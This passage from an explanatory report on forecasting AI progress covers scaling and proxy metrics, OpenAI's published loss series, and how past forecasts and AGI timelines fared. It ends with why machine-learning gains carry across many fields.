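These errors are small, but a 6.7-fold increase is only a little more than a year's usual growth in training compute. The largest models in the study used less than a tenth of the compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy. The method therefore works only once an ability has begun to show. Noise makes predictions from small models difficult in general. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that scores on a single task vary considerably between saved versions of the same model, particularly when the model is small.

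Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for an earlier signal. They gave a model an expert's solution one token at a time and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token before receiving it. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate measures such as how often the expert's next token was among the tokens the model ranked most likely.

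Combinations of these measures produced a ranking of 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the real results, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. The new measures also had roughly half the error of existing methods when predicting later results from early stages of training, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

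This method is an improvement for anyone who already knows which ability to look for. But somebody has to choose the task and supply good solutions, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. In the ranking experiment, the solutions came from other AI models. For a task that no model can do, human experts would probably have to write them.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for tasks where models already have some minimal competence. For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, he proposes looking instead at how much training data exists, how easily developers can reward good work, and how efficiently the human brain does the task. He argued in March 2025 that scientific reasoning should be easier to automate than its reputation suggested, because people are much less efficient at it than at seeing and moving. The mathematical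 results of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well. But his approach doesn't give dates, and his estimate of at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 depends on very uncertain guesses about how much compute it would take to find algorithms as good as the brain's.

### What happens when the training method changes

A fitted relation between compute, loss and scores describes models trained in one particular way. If a new stage of training lets a model with the same loss solve twice as many problems, forecasts based on earlier models will be too low for the next one. Forecasters then have to refit the relation, at first with data from only a handful of models.

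Reasoning models caused a change of this kind in late 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, describes reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed with recent large training runs. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) According to one of these reports, OpenAI's Orion model improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed the general picture, reporting that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to train a smaller model.

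Someone who trusted the disappointing reports and extended the pretraining trend would have forecast slower progress. Instead, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled in speed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company had its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it introduced o1. Those results would have corrected the forecast, but outsiders didn't have them, and no curve fitted to public models could have included them.

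The new method also depended on an ability that had appeared with scale. Wei and colleagues had found that asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers only above roughly 10²³ operations of training compute. GPT-4 was good enough at this for OpenAI to train the skill directly. The smooth fall in loss thus helped make possible a method that changed how loss relates to scores.

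### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models after pretraining but before any later training) from GPT-3.5 onwards. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also by Pachocki, gives the figures as log-perplexity, another name for the loss per token. OpenAI measured it on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. The middle column below converts each figure into the probability the model typically gave the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

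| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | important results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | unknown |

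The models differed much less in how well they predicted than in what they could do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, says that nobody predicted where on the chart each capability would appear.

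thezvi notes that loss on the chart also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the much newer GPT-5.5. Yet METR's time horizon grew 90-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected the two models to be similar. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

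Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact, because a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could easily hide a real improvement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict. The loss of a model that predicts the text as well as before would then rise from 0.91 to 1.01, which is more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

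The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem and make it easier to compare companies. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI gave it access to the test data.

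### Loss as a measure of progress

Pachocki argues that loss is worth tracking because pretraining creates most of a model's ability and later training mainly brings it out. Loss also stays useful longer than individual benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, while OpenAI still measures pretraining progress by loss. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as larger budgets, so Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers it a better basis for limits on AI development than compute alone.

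Some experiments support him. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against loss for models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, and all of them fell on a single curve. On the hardest benchmarks, the models were too small to score much above chance, so the paper plotted how well they predicted the correct answer instead of their accuracy. Agreement on that measure is less surprising, but the pattern also held for accuracy on five easier benchmarks.

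This seems to conflict with the weak correlation of 0.36 that Patel and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different things. The first varied the size and data of otherwise similar models. Patel and colleagues compared six model families with six kinds of later training, which can change ability a great deal without improving the prediction of ordinary text. Loss probably predicts ability well within one family trained in one way, but poorly between families. Even within one kind of training, it can fail to predict results on particular tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that, for models of chemistry, loss fell steadily with scale while results on practical tasks varied widely.

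thezvi raises a further problem, which is that lower loss and better mathematics may have arrived together without one causing the other, since almost everything about the models was improving. OpenAI could investigate this by giving an old base model and a new one the same modern training in reasoning. If the old model stayed far behind, lower loss would look like the cause, or at least a sign of it. If it nearly caught up, the later training would deserve most of the credit. OpenAI has published no such comparison with the series.

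The scale is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach on this code. If that floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left by then. If the floor is 0.30, the same two steps remove about 12% and 17%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a chart of loss could appear to level off while the models still improved quickly.

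He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. The other measurements would matter a great deal, because OpenAI's published figures suggest that a limit on loss just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress up to GPT-5.2.

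## How past forecasts of machine learning have turned out

If growth in machine learning is as hard to predict as the previous two sections suggest, past forecasts should contain large errors. O'Neill and colleagues say that people tend to underestimate exponential change. If that applies to AI forecasters, most of their forecasts should have been too low.

### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate compound growth, which psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers, such as a yearly pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years after the last one is about 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last yearly increase of 93 gets only 613. It was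 not unusual for two thirds of participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth led to larger errors, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

Stango and Zinman (2009) found a similar error in household finance, using American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers asked people how much they would expect to repay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the true rate is about 35%, rather than the tempting answer of 20%, because the buyer repays part of the debt every month and owes only about half of it on average. Nearly all households gave a rate that was too low, and those that underestimated it more also borrowed more and saved less.

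The same habit could make a forecast of AI far too low. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and grows 512-fold. Someone who intuitively allowed for only six of those doublings would expect 64-fold growth.

However, these experiments tested intuition, and a forecaster with a spreadsheet or a logarithmic chart doesn't have to compound growth in their head. The only way to tell whether the bias affects serious AI forecasts is to compare them with what actually happened.

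### Contests on benchmark scores

The best-known test began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

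| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the results for both MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails. The best score on MATH had been 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought bold, and a model reached that score in less than a year. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. At least one researcher had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

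Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and its software had no such limit. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The MATH error was also so large partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

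Forecasters can make this error without exponential growth bias, because benchmark scores follow an S-curve even when the underlying progress is steady. Scores on a test that models nearly always fail can therefore rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's results cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who looked at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed after their release would have given a large jump on MATH a much higher probability.

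Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the eventual MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast by Steinhardt, who was now taking part himself, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many volunteers, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Some of what surprised the other forecasters was already known inside a few companies. One participant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

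The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record on general questions. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. Many had apparently missed Minerva's result, which was already close to 55%, and they raised their forecasts in a later round. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

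The same participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The institute has since started a standing panel of AI experts, and many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results already suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

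A larger set of questions gives a more mixed result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined forecasts that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Of 111 questions, 69 had a clear answer by June 2023, and the forecasts on those questions showed no overall bias in either direction. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of relevant publications. The compute result counts against exponential growth bias as an explanation, because that bias would lead people to underestimate compute, the quantity whose exponential growth is best established.

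Forecasts for 2025 were much closer than the one for MATH in 2022, though the two largest errors were again underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the scores at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%.

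### Three verdicts on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described much faster progress than the forecasts in these contests. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a volunteer on the project, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The scenario was one detailed course of events, and it was faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median forecast of 2031 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work.

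Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities in the AI 2027 scenario had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

The forecasters graded their own scenario, and the result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method, although it was less flattering. By every method, the scenario had overestimated measured progress, whereas forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had underestimated it.

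Naam finds a much larger error when he compares the scenario with real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026, he estimates that AI can do research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. In the scenario, AI could by then do software tasks that take months, and Naam concludes that it overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

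Part of that gap comes from comparing different scales. The scenario measured task length as METR does, and someone who already knows a project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. The scenario included a warning that the two scales could differ. Dividing the gap by ten to account for this still leaves it more than tenfold. A hundredfold gap is just under seven doublings, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the horizon has been growing more slowly than that in real work.

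In the third comparison, Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's November assessment of Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026 by an amount that the scenario reached only five months later. The scenario was somewhat too fast on benchmarks and much too fast on the length of real tasks but, by this estimate, too slow on the feedback from AI to AI research, which its plot depends on most.

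### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a well-known overestimate in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Steve Lohr of The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since then, to more than 400. Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

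Hinton's prediction about capability was partly right, since models did become good at many narrow tasks in reading scans. But his advice about employment was wrong because it assumed that better image analysis would quickly remove the need for radiologists.

Forecasts for driverless cars failed by a wider margin. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By then Waymo, the leading American operator, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few cities.

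Slow adoption only partly explains the delay in self-driving cars. For years the cars could handle ordinary traffic but were not reliable enough in rare situations to do without a human driver. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest made a similar error on a smaller scale. Of the four subjects, only robustness, measured on altered CIFAR-10 images, progressed more slowly than forecast. People may be overestimating how quickly models become reliable, even while they underestimate how quickly average scores rise.

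Early forecasters also overlooked whole areas in which AI later did well. Erdil reproduces a table of what AI could and couldn't do from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation. In an influential 2013 economics paper on job automation, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to specify the rules for any task a computer took over. Deep learning made that assumption obsolete. Such forecasts were too low because forecasters treated future AI as an improved version of the AI of their day.

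### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI can't yet be checked against an outcome, but the way they have been revised gives some idea of how much confidence they deserve. Early estimates varied widely. Erdil recalls that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was a century or more away.

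Forecasts in large surveys have since moved sharply earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The same researchers expected the full automation of labour only in 2116, though that was 48 years sooner than in the previous survey. Rewording the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, which is about as much as the 13-year revision.

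Forecast dates have also moved later. By 2025, Metaculus forecasters had cut their estimate of the time until general AI from 50 years to about five, or around 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. By July 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Metaculus definition includes some robotics, so the date can move later even when language models are improving quickly.

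Lifland's own forecasts moved much further. His median date for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after corrections to his group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers. By November 2025, preliminary results from a new model had moved it to 2035.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for an automated coder had moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the earlier dates was that new measurements showed METR's time horizon doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need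 from three years to one. With a horizon that doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, the dates were slightly earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore also began to extrapolate how much AI raises software engineers' productivity and how much revenue AI companies earn.

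METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest revision, in November 2026. By the group's calculation, it implies that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They tried several ways of dating the arrival of AI that could replace a company's entire research staff:

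| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

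The methods draw heavily on evidence from a single company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The February 2027 date also comes from the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. Filtering its runs keeps only futures to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model's structure was at fault, the remaining runs could be wrong in other ways. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

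thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks that much of the revision corrects an earlier failure to believe what the companies were saying about their own progress, and he worries that some people are now overreacting.

If forecasters process evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland's dates meet that standard, because they moved by years in both directions within 20 months. They also show that one new report can change an informed forecast by about three years, so any single date from this group will probably change.

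### Whether the errors have a consistent direction

Scored forecasts of benchmark results have more often been too low than too high. The main exceptions are the test of robustness and the *AI 2027* scenario. Well-known forecasts of real-world use have mostly been too high, but revenue is a large exception. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated the frontier AI companies' combined revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. That trend implies roughly $46 billion a year by the end of July 2026, when Anthropic alone was reportedly above $65 billion.

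Selective memory could produce much of this pattern even if forecasters had no bias. The record score on a benchmark can't fall, so if the record is 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% can be at most 5.8 points too high, but it can be 87 points too low. Any very large error about a new benchmark must therefore be an underestimate. A prediction that a profession will disappear by a given year can be wrong only by overstating the change, because nothing more extreme than complete replacement can happen.

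People also remember bold predictions by famous researchers and executives, some of whom had products to sell, and forget cautious predictions. In 2004 the economists Levy and Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Within about six years, Google's cars were driving on public roads. Forecasts about driving have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, but critics of AI forecasting usually quote the optimistic ones by Musk and Zimmer.

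Successful forecasts are also remembered selectively. Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster largely because of a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the following years unusually well. Astral Codex Ten lists its errors: AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't come. Those two errors fit the general pattern, but the essay is famous because it was mostly right, and nobody has counted the comparable essays from 2021 that were wrong.

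Contests that fix their questions in advance are largely protected from selective memory, and their forecasters still underestimated progress on benchmarks. Prieto's 69 questions showed this bias but no overall bias, and the two largest errors in the 2025 survey were also underestimates. The tendency is probably real, though much smaller in recent forecasts than the MATH result would suggest. No comparable set of scored forecasts exists for real-world use of AI. The belief that people overestimate such use is based mostly on a few memorable failures, and selective memory could explain much of that belief.

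## Why progress in machine learning carries over to many fields

In machine learning, the same training procedure works in many fields, and often the same trained model does too. Rules that a programmer writes for translating Spanish, however, don't help in reading a medical scan. Some fields may still benefit more or sooner than others from progress in machine learning.

### General-purpose technologies

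Economists call a technology general-purpose if it meets three criteria that go back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995). Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Pervasiveness: many sectors use the technology.
- Improvement: the technology itself is rapidly getting better.
- Further innovation: the sectors that use it make new inventions because of it.

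The electric motor met all three. It changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building, and firms in these sectors reorganised their work around it.

Fast growth satisfies only the improvement criterion. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Chess programs changed how players prepare and how organisers look for cheats, but they had little effect outside chess. Programmers wrote most of the older engines' knowledge by hand, and rules about pawns and exposed kings don't help with other problems.

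DNA sequencing improved even faster than computing. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell roughly 100,000-fold in some twenty years, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. Doubling every two years would give only about a thousandfold improvement over the same period. Cheap sequencing transformed much of biology and helped doctors, police and archaeologists. But a sequencer produces only one kind of information, so most of the economy has little use for it.

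Machine learning clearly meets the improvement criterion. It also meets the pervasiveness criterion, at least in research, since scientists in dozens of fields now use it. Further innovation is harder to establish, because it requires showing that users invented things they would not have invented otherwise. There are famous examples, such as the prediction of protein structures that earned part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Cockburn and colleagues also found that publications on learning algorithms shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009. But neither these examples nor that shift shows that most sectors are inventing more.

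The criteria can reinforce one another. A hospital that finds a new use for image models adds to the demand that pays for the next model, which retailers and farmers can then use too. But the hospital receives none of their gains, so it has less reason to experiment than would be best for everyone. Cockburn and colleagues describe this as a reason general-purpose technologies can attract too little investment.

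### How one improvement reaches many fields

The same training procedure works on any data that a computer can encode as numbers. Text becomes a list of tokens, an image becomes a grid of brightness values, and a protein becomes a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 amino acids.

Better network designs can therefore move between fields. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, began with convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition. Its second version used components derived from the transformer and was much more accurate. Chess engines benefited too. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, added a small neural network whose design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of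 chess.

People can also adapt a trained model to a new field. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of general text, and a hospital then trains it further on 10 million tokens of medical notes. Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the hospital needs only a millionth of the original compute. Often the model needs no further training, because a user can put instructions and a few examples in the input.

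Pretraining on general text also proved better than specialisation for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, with models that came some years later. These had learned to predict the next token of largely unfiltered web text, and they overtook specialised models on one language task after another.

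A model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, as Zeytoon-Nejad notes in *AI and the Economy* (2026). If a base model costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs $100,000, then a thousand adaptations sharing the cost of the base model come to $1.1 million each. Veterinary researchers could not pay for a billion-dollar model, but they can use one that programmers and office workers have already paid for.

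Many applications simply send the user's input to a base model and display its answer. When a better model comes out, the maker of a legal or medical application can switch to it without doing any research. A model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task, so a careful firm will test it first. Even with testing, switching costs little compared with fitting new motors in a factory.

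Machine learning can also speed up research in other fields. Cockburn and colleagues compare it to hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in the 1950s. Hybridisation let breeders develop many new varieties, each suited to a different locality, and Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing". Such a method can eventually matter more than any single product. Suppose productivity in a field grows by 2% a year. One invention might give a one-time gain of 10%. A research tool that raises the growth rate to 3% would make productivity about 10% higher after ten years, and about 34% higher after thirty, than it would have been with 2% growth.

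A method of invention can still be useful in only one field. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer, changed biomedical research but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues considered deep learning unusual because it could be both a method of invention and a technology with a very wide range of uses. They added that each application also needs large, detailed data sets. A company that holds such data has good reasons not to share them, so better algorithms may do little for a field whose data are scarce or private.

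### Benchmark scores that rise together

If these mechanisms are strong, a model that is better at one kind of task should usually be better at others. Epoch AI calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as for pairs from the same category.

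Researchers summarise such patterns with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If *K* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and the analysis gives each of them equal variance, the first component accounts for

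(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

of the variation. Four unrelated benchmarks would give 25%, and four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 would give 80%.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 base models from 21 families. The benchmarks tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first component was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The next two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%.

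Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The families differed mainly in how much capability they got from the same compute. The components also predicted results on tasks outside the original tests. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent that acts over several steps. This is stronger evidence of carry-over than the correlations alone, though programming ability, not the general average, mattered most for that prediction.

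*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that Ruan and colleagues set each model's capabilities equal to its scores on the three components. Anything that raises many test scores together therefore counts as capability, including training on the test questions.

Later studies also found a large common factor, but its size varied. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming over four periods.

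| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that reasoning models caused the final drop, because they improved more at tasks that need a long search for the answer than at those that need broad recall. But the last period includes only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Old benchmarks could also explain part of the drop. When several models score close to the maximum, the differences between their scores are partly noise, which lowers the correlation.

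Epoch AI used a larger, newer set of benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that did well at agentic tasks and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

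### Why correlation does not mean equal progress

A high correlation between two fields doesn't show that they are progressing at the same speed. Suppose four successive models get these scores:

| Model | Score in field A | Score in field B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 40 | 11 |
| Third | 60 | 12 |
| Fourth | 80 | 13 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because every gain in field A comes with a gain in field B. But the models improved by 60 points in A and only 3 in B. Correlation measures how consistently two scores rise together, regardless of how much each one rises.

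Scores on different tests can also rise together without any transfer of skill. Children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because they are older. Similarly, newer models are better at nearly everything, so any comparison across several years of releases will show high correlations. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. Human test-takers are much more independent of one another.

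The common factor therefore has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at many tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on each ability in turn. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

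Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become outstanding at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries seems better evidence, though that data might also improve performance in other fields. Researchers could write a benchmark for an unusual skill and see whether general capability predicts the results, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for them.

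If the contingent explanation is mostly right, capability could still rise across many fields, but only while developers can pay for each improvement separately. Fields with few paying customers would fall behind, and a drop in AI revenue would slow progress everywhere. If the deep explanation is right, even a field that no developer cares about would keep benefiting.

### AI methods in 46 scientific fields

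Scientists' use of machine learning provides evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined about 228 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints from 1960 to 2024, with yearly figures for 46 fields from 1985 onwards. Earlier studies had searched for AI terms, which also turns up papers that only discuss AI, so Castro-Torres and colleagues wanted to count only works that used AI to collect or analyse data.

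The researchers gave each abstract to a small language model, which copied out the sentences about methods, then listed the methods in those sentences and labelled each one as AI or not. To check the labels, they had people read 911 abstracts, with three readers for each. The readers agreed with the model on 83% of the works it marked as using AI, and the model found 96% of the works that the readers had identified as using AI.

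Abstracts often leave out methods, so the study probably underestimates the use of AI. In about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, the same approach found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts. The share rose over time in both, so the upward trend is more reliable than the estimated share itself.

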